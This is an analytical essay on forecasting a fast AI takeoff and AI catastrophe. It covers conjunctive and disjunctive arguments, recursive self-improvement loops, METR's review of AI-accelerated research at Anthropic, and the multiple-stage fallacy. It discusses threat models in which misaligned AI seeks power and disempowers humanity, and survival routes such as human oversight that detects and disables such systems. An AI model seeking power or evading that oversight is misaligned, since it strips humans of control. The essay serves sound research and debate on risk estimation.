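In 2011, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked whether the argument for a fast takeoff is conjunctive, meaning that every premise must hold, and argued that it is. In a follow-up, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, he listed five premises: fast, dangerous self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible; it is the default result of building general AI; and people will develop general AI quickly. He concluded that the case for a fast takeoff was "strongly conjunctive".

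His most concrete doubts concern resources. Half a gram of antimatter would match the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, but he noted that making that much would take two billion years. He also imagined sending 100 leading scientists and strategists back in time with machine guns to fight the Roman Empire. They would run out of ammunition, because making more takes an industrial civilisation. An AI might likewise know how to build better hardware without being able to build it.

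Kruel's list is less demanding than it looks, because anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible. Those three premises together are therefore exactly as probable as economic feasibility alone, and a reader who discounts the conclusion once for each premise is mistaken.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the opposite position in 2023. He argued that an AI with human-level ability across the sciences would soon far outperform people. Any one of several advantages would be enough, such as greater speed, better mathematics or the ability to use more hardware. On his account, the slow outcome is the conjunctive one, because all of these advantages would have to fail for AI to stay near the human level while society adapted.

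Kruel and Bensinger were talking about different events. Kruel's requires AI to improve itself rapidly, while Bensinger's requires only that AI outperform people. Bensinger also assumed that someone had already built a system with human-level scientific ability. Both could be right if AI surpassed people through speed and copying but was hard to improve. The advantages Bensinger attributed to AI also overlap, since a shortage of computing power would weaken several of them at once.

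A reader who replied to Kruel's 2011 post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, called the choice a false dichotomy because anyone can write such an event in either form. For example, a takeoff that requires AI researchers and either better software or better chips sounds conjunctive, but the same takeoff sounds disjunctive if described as requiring either AI researchers and better software, or AI researchers and better chips.

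With invented, independent probabilities of 80% for AI researchers, 50% for software and 40% for chips, both descriptions give 56%. A person who treated the two routes in the second description as independent would get 59%, because both routes need the same AI researchers. The result depends on the probabilities and the connections between them, so the reader was right that the form of the description doesn't settle it.

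### A sequence thinker's estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that a sequence thinker gives an 80% chance that AI can do nearly all AI research. If it can, they give a 60% chance that returns stay high enough for progress to keep accelerating. If returns stay high, they give a 50% chance that neither hardware nor experiments hold AI back, and if neither does, a 60% chance that growth outpaces society's response. The probability that all four claims are true is then about 14%.

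They then add two other routes to a fast takeoff. If returns are too low for lasting acceleration, they put a 20% chance on the first jump, when AI replaces human researchers, being large enough by itself that society can't keep up. If returns are high but hardware is a limit, they put a 10% chance on AI-designed chips removing that limit soon enough for a fast takeoff.

| Route to a fast takeoff | If high returns are 60% likely | If high returns are 30% likely |
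|---|---|---|
| All four links hold | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| A large first jump, without lasting acceleration | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| AI-designed chips remove the hardware limit | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Total | 23.2% | 19.6% |

Halving the probability of high returns halves the estimate for the four-link route but reduces the total estimate by only about a sixth. Showing that returns are probably low therefore weakens the overall argument less than it seems to, unless a large first jump is also unlikely.

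The sequence thinker acts on the 23%. If they believe the stakes are a million times those of any other problem, they will put preparing for a fast takeoff first, even though they may have spent only a minute guessing the 20% for the first jump.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examined the alternative routes more carefully. AI could improve AI software, design better chips or, with the help of robots, build more chips. They estimated how likely progress would be to keep accelerating once AI had fully taken over each kind of work. They left out human obstacles such as regulation.

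| Work that AI has taken over | Chance that progress accelerates | Longest typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about three months to train a new model |
| Software and chip design | about 75% | many months to produce a new stock of chips |
| Software, chip design and chip production | about 90% | years to build factories |

They gave chip design a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, and chip production 80%. If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 96.5%. They estimated 90%, which implies that the loops tend to fail together.

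The combination most likely to accelerate also has the longest delays. A takeoff that waits years for factories gives society time to respond, so a sequence thinker shouldn't use the 90% as the probability of high returns in an argument for a *fast* takeoff. The 50% for software is closer to the right figure, but it isn't robust. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 doublings in software progress, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below.

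In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord showed how much depends on delays. He discusses a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI does the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The model predicts that speed becomes infinite after four years.

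If each doubling takes at least some minimum time, speed can't become infinite in a finite time. With a minimum of three months, for example, speed grows 16-fold in the first 3.75 years and another 16-fold in every year after that. Ord proved more generally that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it very unlikely that this time can get arbitrarily close to zero.

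Ord's result makes the most extreme version of the argument less likely, but it doesn't make a fast takeoff unlikely. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would still bring a decade of progress, and he thinks that could be dangerous enough.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned the link about returns into a condition that researchers can test with data. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same ability takes half as much computing to train, and let C be the capability of the AI. With staff and computing fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

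(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of C on new discoveries) × (effect of A on C) > 1

The first term measures how much earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The product measures the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds more improvements. If the first term were 0.6 and the product 0.5, neither would sustain acceleration alone, but together they would. Assessing each loop separately would miss this.

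Such a loop also differs from a chain argument because a strong effect can make up for a weak one, as long as the weak one isn't zero.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year, so they assumed that efficiency grows in proportion to effort. They calculated that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

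Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with reports from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and concluded that the loop was still too weak to sustain acceleration, although it was probably getting stronger.

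The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, which cover different parts of the training process. The table shows what their formula gives for some of these estimates, keeping their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
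|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point would be above the threshold under the tenfold estimate. But if AI had made Anthropic's staff only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is below all four thresholds. The published estimates are therefore consistent with either answer.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI may improve faster at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than at the messier work that makes up much of the economy.

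Ord points out that low returns now could rise later, and high returns could fall. So without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, even a long series of good measurements can't confirm or rule out that an explosion is under way. The measurements are still evidence, but weaker evidence than a threshold of exactly 1 makes them seem.

### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic has set itself a warning line, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez explains that the company's August 2026 risk report said its models had not reached this line. Anthropic then invited METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, to examine the claim, and METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data.

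METR's best guess, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. Human researchers still controlled the process.

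These findings conflict less with Anthropic's denial than they first appear to. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just below the threshold. The range would be about 1.2 to 2.6, so METR's estimate is compatible with Anthropic being above or below it. The findings also describe October, two months after the risk report.

Rodriguez describes a graph of test scores that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, but a doubled pace doesn't establish self-sustaining acceleration. AI assistance could have produced a single step up, after which progress continues at the new pace. Anthropic was also using more computing power than before, whereas the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' model concerns what would happen if computing power stayed fixed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that more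 AI participation in research doesn't by itself show a sustained process of improvement.

However, the doubling may understate how much AI has sped up the research itself. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI assistance speeds up research work but does not directly supply more chips or data, so the research must have sped up by far more than overall progress has.

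In the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. If both affect capability equally, efficiency would have to grow about fortyfold a year to double the total pace of progress. Algorithmic progress would then be about 3.4 times as fast as before. A sceptic could reply that a fortyfold gain is so far above existing estimates that the pace may not have doubled, and that Anthropic's scores may be rising faster than its models' general ability.

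METR also collected reports from staff, who said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If the newer model were less than five points ahead on the capabilities index, the increase would exceed 15% per point. But these are informal self-reports, and total research output rises less than staff productivity because research also needs experiments and computing.

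Outsiders can't check METR's 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) also notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to go public benefits from appearing to be ahead. But Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low figure, since it plans to have stricter safeguards in place by the time it crosses its threshold.

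### Can society keep up?

Researchers have measured this link least. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, such as those about new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies.

There is some evidence that society can also slow the process down by restricting the supply of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that American developers have cancelled $85 billion of data-centre projects in three years, and that local opposition stopped at least 20 in the first three months of 2026. But a software loop that runs on existing chips would leave much less time for such opposition to work.

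### A cluster thinker's decision

A cluster thinker deciding whether to fund preparations for a fast takeoff treats the four-link argument as one perspective and growth history as another. Hanson counts three lasting jumps in that history, so a further one is unlikely in any given decade.

Expert opinion is a third perspective. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Clark was predicting a different event, and a system with that ability might still not cause a fast takeoff.

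The cluster thinker also considers current measurements, such as METR's. The table gives invented estimates of how much good the preparations would do and how far each estimate might move with further study. The weights come from Karnofsky's formula, which divides by the square of the uncertainty.

| Perspective | Estimated good | Uncertainty | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-link argument | 60 | 100 | 2% |
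| Growth history | 5 | 20 | 40% |
| Expert opinion | 20 | 20 | 40% |
| Current measurements | 30 | 30 | 18% |

The combined estimate is about 16, so the cluster thinker would instead fund a project that reliably does 20 units of good. A sequence thinker who relied on the four-link argument would use its estimate of 60 and fund the preparations.

Then researchers study the individual links and reduce the argument's uncertainty from 100 to 25. The argument now gets 21% of the weight, whatever its estimate. If its estimate stays at 60, the combined estimate rises to about 25, and the cluster thinker switches to funding the preparations. If the research instead lowers the argument's estimate to zero, the combined estimate falls to about 12.

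The weight increases in both cases because it depends on how much the estimate could still change, not on whether the estimate is high or low. Someone who gave the argument more weight only after favourable measurements would be weighting evidence by its conclusion. The same applies to a sceptic who calls Cunningham and colleagues' model too speculative to support a fast takeoff but cites its result that the loop is still too weak.

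Measuring one link well only partly reduces the uncertainty of the result if the others remain guesses. If four links contribute equally and independently to that uncertainty, measuring one perfectly removes only a quarter of the variance. Research is therefore most useful on the links that people know least about, which now include society's response and the effect of AI on research as a whole.

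A new measurement can also make an argument less robust if it contradicts the model people had used, because they may have to conclude that they understood the process less well than they thought. For example, a jump to fortyfold yearly gains in efficiency would raise the estimated pace of progress, but it would also cast doubt on a model calibrated with threefold gains.

A cluster thinker has to avoid counting the same measurement more than once. METR's report can support the link about AI research or count as a separate perspective, but it shouldn't count fully as both. Expert opinion after November 2026 also overlaps with the report. Four days after the report was published, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

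Companies could make several links in the argument more robust by publishing data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues' model depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems that do research, but they found no figures for it. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each round of training takes.

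## Does splitting a scenario into stages make it look too unlikely?

Splitting a scenario into stages makes it look too unlikely if people give the stages probabilities that are too low, which they often have reasons to do. Yudkowsky called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages an outcome has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. Yudkowsky thought people could make almost any outcome look unlikely this way, including ones that go on to happen.

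His main example was an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying 50% across six stages gives about 1.6%.

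By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. With a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, he would have had a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75%. After Trump's last rivals began to drop out, Silver wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*).

One result can't prove that 2% was the wrong estimate, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. It is still evidence, because a forecaster who had said 20% would have given the actual result ten times the probability, which is a likelihood ratio of 10 in that forecaster's favour.

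### How the number gets too low

Silver knew that when he multiplied the stages' probabilities, each had to be conditional on Trump passing the earlier stages. But Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chances of collecting delegates in the spring from how he seemed in August. If Trump had already passed four stages, he would be a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing any stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. The candidate then has a 50% chance of passing each stage considered on its own. But a candidate who keeps passing is probably strong, so passing the later stages becomes more likely.

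| Stage | Chance considered alone | Chance given that the candidate passed all earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 87% |
| Product | 1.6% | 11% |

Multiplying the wrong column makes the estimate about seven times too low. Someone using the right column would give the candidate a 72% chance after four stages, close to what the markets gave Trump. Yudkowsky added that even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one.

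Another error is to leave out alternative routes that skip some of the stages. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so he didn't need the endgame stage. Leaving out this route made little difference to Silver's estimate, since dropping one stage only raises it from 1.6% to 3.1%.

People also hesitate to give very high probabilities, and the more stages there are, the more this costs.

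| Probability of each stage | Three stages | Six stages | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | about 2% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |

If an outcome has a 50% chance and someone splits it into six equally likely stages, each stage needs a probability of about 89%. A person who has read about overconfidence may be reluctant to write down a number that high six times. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also keep adding stages. Splitting a stage in two doesn't change the outcome's probability, so each new stage needs a higher probability than the original. For example, a 50% stage becomes two stages of about 71% each.

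### Is it a fallacy at all?

The product rule is a theorem, so if multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives a wrong answer, at least one of those probabilities is wrong or the outcome didn't need every stage. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore slightly misleading. Pointing out that an estimate has many stages doesn't refute it, and a critic still has to say which probability should be higher or which route to the outcome is missing.

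Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, saying that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, he had thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person would cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He gave one alternative route, physically reviving a frozen body, less than a 0.1% chance.

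He did concede a mistake in his first version, which had so many categories for "other" problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure. He fixed this, but denied that he had wanted a low number. He had hoped cryonics would work, and had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up.

Kaufman also pointed out that people often use the method to predict what share of potential customers will buy something. They estimate the share who continue at each step and multiply, which he thought worked much better than guessing the final share directly. This is a good argument for the method when people can count the customers who get through each step. There are no such counts for the steps towards an AI catastrophe, so the method can help people organise their guesses but gives them no way to correct them.

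### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, applied the method to AI in a detailed report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked whether AI systems that people have lost control of will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

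| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% |
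| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith anticipated the objections to this format. He warned that readers estimating the probability of a later premise may not adjust enough for the truth of the earlier ones, that adding premises may drive the result down, and that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises. But he also warned that using very few premises can hide how many assumptions the argument depends on.

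As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he was already used to the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He called the estimate unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for each premise, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

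In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen to over 10%. Small changes to several premises can produce an increase that large. Raising the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the result, although none of them rises by more than 12 percentage points. These figures are only an illustration, because he didn't say in his note on the revision which premises he changed.

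Other people got very different answers from the same argument. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported that he had filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low" and gave his own estimate of at least 77%.

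Soares worried that the six-premise format encourages the multiple-stage fallacy. He used only three premises himself, which match Carlsmith's shorter version.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 85% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned systems in use cause an existential catastrophe. | 20% | 95% |
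| All three | 5% | 77% |

The number of stages can't directly explain this gap, because both columns have three. The last premise accounts for the largest part of it. If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's 95% for that premise, his result would rise from about 5% to 22%. Adopting only Soares's figure for the first premise would raise it to 6%.

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about what people would do after the first serious failures. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", meaning harmful but containable failures, and thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond. He pointed out that nuclear accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Soares expected an incompetent response. He also thought few systems would be capable enough to do great harm but weak enough for people to correct, so there might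 be few useful warnings. The multi-stage format may still have influenced Carlsmith's 20%, but changing it wouldn't settle this disagreement.

### Errors that run through every stage

In 2023 AronT, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued that people overrate missing routes as an explanation for the fallacy. He thought catastrophes that avoid one of Carlsmith's premises were fairly unlikely. He believed the bigger problem was that people make correlated errors in their conditional probabilities, and he was about 75% confident that his claims were largely correct.

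Stages can be correlated because one general belief affects several of them. Someone who thinks sudden changes are common will tend to expect both that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will take over quickly. An opponent who learns that alignment turned out to be hard should therefore also consider a sudden takeover more likely. In practice, the opponent may grant that alignment is hard for the sake of argument without revising their belief about how common sudden changes are.

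The success of other forecasters is also evidence. AronT compared this to an investor who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. The investor should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even without finding out what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. Likewise, if the first three stages of a scenario go the way a rival forecaster predicted, the rival's forecast for the fourth deserves more trust.

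Carlsmith's and Soares's figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a reader thinks Carlsmith and Soares are equally likely to have the right overall picture. Averaging their probabilities for each premise gives 75%, 65% and 57.5%, which multiply to 28%. Averaging their final answers gives 41%, which is the figure that follows from the reader's beliefs. If the first two premises turn out to be true, Soares's picture becomes much more credible than Carlsmith's, and the probability of the last premise should rise from 57.5% to 79%.

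AronT looked for this pattern in the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave. He found that most of the correlations between premises were positive, so reviewers who rated one premise as likely tended to rate others as likely too. But he warned that readers should give this almost no weight. There were few reviewers, the correlations weren't independent, and he had left out one reviewer and filled in numbers for Soares, whose premises didn't match the other reviewers'.

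Better data of this kind still would not settle his main claim. They could show that people's general outlooks affect all their answers, but a pessimist and an optimist can each condition correctly on the earlier stages and still differ at every stage. To show that people underestimate the later stages, researchers would have to compare what people say when imagining an early success with what they say after seeing it.

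AronT also gave a mathematical argument based on logical inductors, idealised reasoners that learn which patterns of statements to trust. If such a reasoner assumes that a simple process has produced many true statements in a row, it becomes nearly certain that the next one will be true too. The result holds as the number of statements grows without limit, so it is little help in deciding how far to adjust the probability of the next statement after three or four.

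### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The longest of these chains concerns the speed of AI progress. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

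| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms. | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans. | 40% |
| Running them costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent. | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale. | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively. | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress. | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay. | 90% |
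| War doesn't derail progress. | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress. | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress. | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defended doing it. They had kept the steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and had conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps having happened. This sometimes lowered the later probabilities. For example, they expected a country that fell behind in AI to be more likely to start a war, and governments to regulate more heavily once AI threatened people's jobs. Success at one stage can provoke resistance at the next, so conditioning can lower estimates, whereas AronT expected it to raise them.

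Readers still disputed the conditioning. In the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version of the paper, the defence was that the finished, cheap AGI can't help build the factories it needs in order to exist, so the forecast could assume only its predecessors, such as AGI that is still expensive. A commenter replied that those predecessors could speed up research and many other kinds of work for years before 2043.

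The steps that involve software look more likely now than they did in 2023. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters moved their median dates for an automated coder earlier, one from late 2029 to mid-2028 and the other from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier. These forecasts are opinions rather than measurements. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds that the gain in coding speed reported by Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months, though the reported gain is probably too high.

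Raising both software steps to 95% increases the total only from 0.4% to 1.5%, so the other steps matter more. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate it grows more than tenfold in two years, which is some evidence for the step about chips and power. But part of the growth may come from better chips rather than more of them, and nobody knows whether it can last until 2043.

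The 16% for cost is the lowest number in the chain and depends on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by a factor of no more than about 100 within 15 years. They were very unsure how much computing AGI would need compared with a brain. If AI systems did expert work with far less computing than a brain seems to use, both low costs and good algorithms would become more probable. A few connected revisions like these can raise the total considerably. With invented values of 95% for both software steps, 60% for cost, and 80% for chips and power, and everything else unchanged, the total rises about 25-fold, to about 10%.

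One critic tried to quantify how unreliable such estimates are by assuming that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, and that this chance falls steadily to 50% for the sixth. Multiplying these chances gives only an 8% chance of not underestimating any stage. But this calculation also multiplies six stages, and its inputs are no better supported than the estimates the critic questions. A slight underestimate at one stage also distorts the final estimate much less than the critic's conclusion suggests.

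Even if the 0.4% were right, the risk of catastrophe could still be 1% or higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought their definition mattered for dangers that come from AI doing ordinary work on a huge scale. They noted that a superintelligent system might use nanorobots or viruses against humanity. It would need to do this only once, so the cost per hour would be irrelevant. They also thought AGI was likely eventually and agreed that it might threaten humanity's existence.

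### The same mistake in reverse

People can also overestimate the chance of an outcome that could happen in any of several ways. If there are six independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is about 11%. Someone reluctant to write down any number below 10% would give each route 10% and get about 47%. Inventing more routes raises the estimate further, just as inventing more stages lowers it for a chain.

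Overlapping routes make this worse. In an example from Kaufman, someone gives a 50% chance to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. These numbers are consistent only if a war with one country would always be a war with both. Otherwise the overall chance of war has to be above 50%, or the chances for the two countries have to be lower. People who say that the case for AI risk is "disjunctive" often give no numbers, so nobody can catch this kind of mistake.

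One argument can have both forms. A single AI project might cause a catastrophe only if several things go wrong, so someone might put its risk at 5%. With ten such projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40% if their risks are independent, but still 5% if either all of them cause a catastrophe or none do.

Several reviewers wanted to reverse Carlsmith's argument and treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Soares argued this, and Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Lifland thought Carlsmith's focus on how humanity could avoid a catastrophe might bias readers towards low estimates. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Humanity avoids the catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain if any one of the six premises fails, but reaching lasting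 safety could require good technical work, careful companies and cooperation between governments all at once.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead started from survival but kept it easy in form. They described four ways in which humanity might survive AI for the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
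- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable AI systems that do have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy. Each percentage in the table is the chance that a route works if the ones above it have failed.

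| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

They also considered someone who gives each of the four routes to survival a 5% to 25% chance of working. They put the resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

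Cappelen and colleagues concluded that the risk is significant, at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight need at least a 75% chance between them to keep the risk below 5%. They thought this was overconfident, given the problems with each route. For example, a ban would need every country to resist the benefits of AI, and human overseers make mistakes.

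Their argument is stronger because it reaches a 5% chance of destruction in a format that makes destruction look unlikely. But the result still depends on good conditional probabilities. They acknowledged that conflict between humans and AI would make both alignment and oversight harder. If the moderate optimist's 50% chance that oversight works falls to 20% once alignment has failed, the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 10%. If the argument leaves out a way to survive, its estimate is too high. A fifth route that works 20% of the time when the others fail would lower the original 6.25% to 5%.

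They also argued that even small risks from imperfect oversight would add up over the thousands of years they consider. A constant 0.1% chance of failure each year, independent of other years, gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 years. If the yearly risk instead starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a tenth every year, the total is only about 1%. They expected safety to fall behind from time to time as AI gains new abilities, which is a reason to doubt that the risk would decline steadily, but the total risk depends on how often and how badly safety falls behind.

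Carlsmith's argument has the same structure as *AI Survival Stories*. In an appendix, Carlsmith restated his six premises as six ways things could go well, with chances of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and got a 95% chance of avoiding his scenario. Multiplying moderate probabilities favours the outcome that needs only one route to work. Four routes to survival at 50% each give a 94% chance of survival, but that falls to 6% if all four are required, because any one failure would bring destruction.

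Someone who finds all eight probabilities reasonable has contradicted themselves, because both descriptions are meant to cover the same future. To resolve the contradiction, they have to work out which routes would actually be enough for survival, which requirements are necessary, and which probabilities change once the others are known.

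## Does weighing many perspectives lean towards optimism about AI risk?

Weighing many perspectives tends to favor optimism if most of them rest on past experience, because AI has never caused a catastrophe. Optimism here means giving such a catastrophe a comparatively low probability. This tendency weakens once a person notices that several reassuring perspectives make the same point, and some perspectives give reasons for concern.

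A critic of cluster thinking could make the charge of bias like this:

1. The case for an AI catastrophe is an inside view of a situation that nobody has experienced.
2. Cluster thinking limits the influence of uncertain inside views.
3. The remaining perspectives mostly suggest that life will continue as before.
4. Cluster thinking therefore favours optimism, whether or not the danger is real.

A sound method gives low estimates when the risk is low. The critic's complaint is that cluster thinking would give low estimates even if the risk were high.

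The second premise matches Karnofsky's own description in his GiveWell post, where he wrote that outside views usually dominate highly uncertain inside views, whatever those inside views conclude. But a reassuring theory of why developers will keep control of advanced AI is also an inside view, and a cluster thinker should give it little weight if it is just as speculative as the arguments for AI risk.

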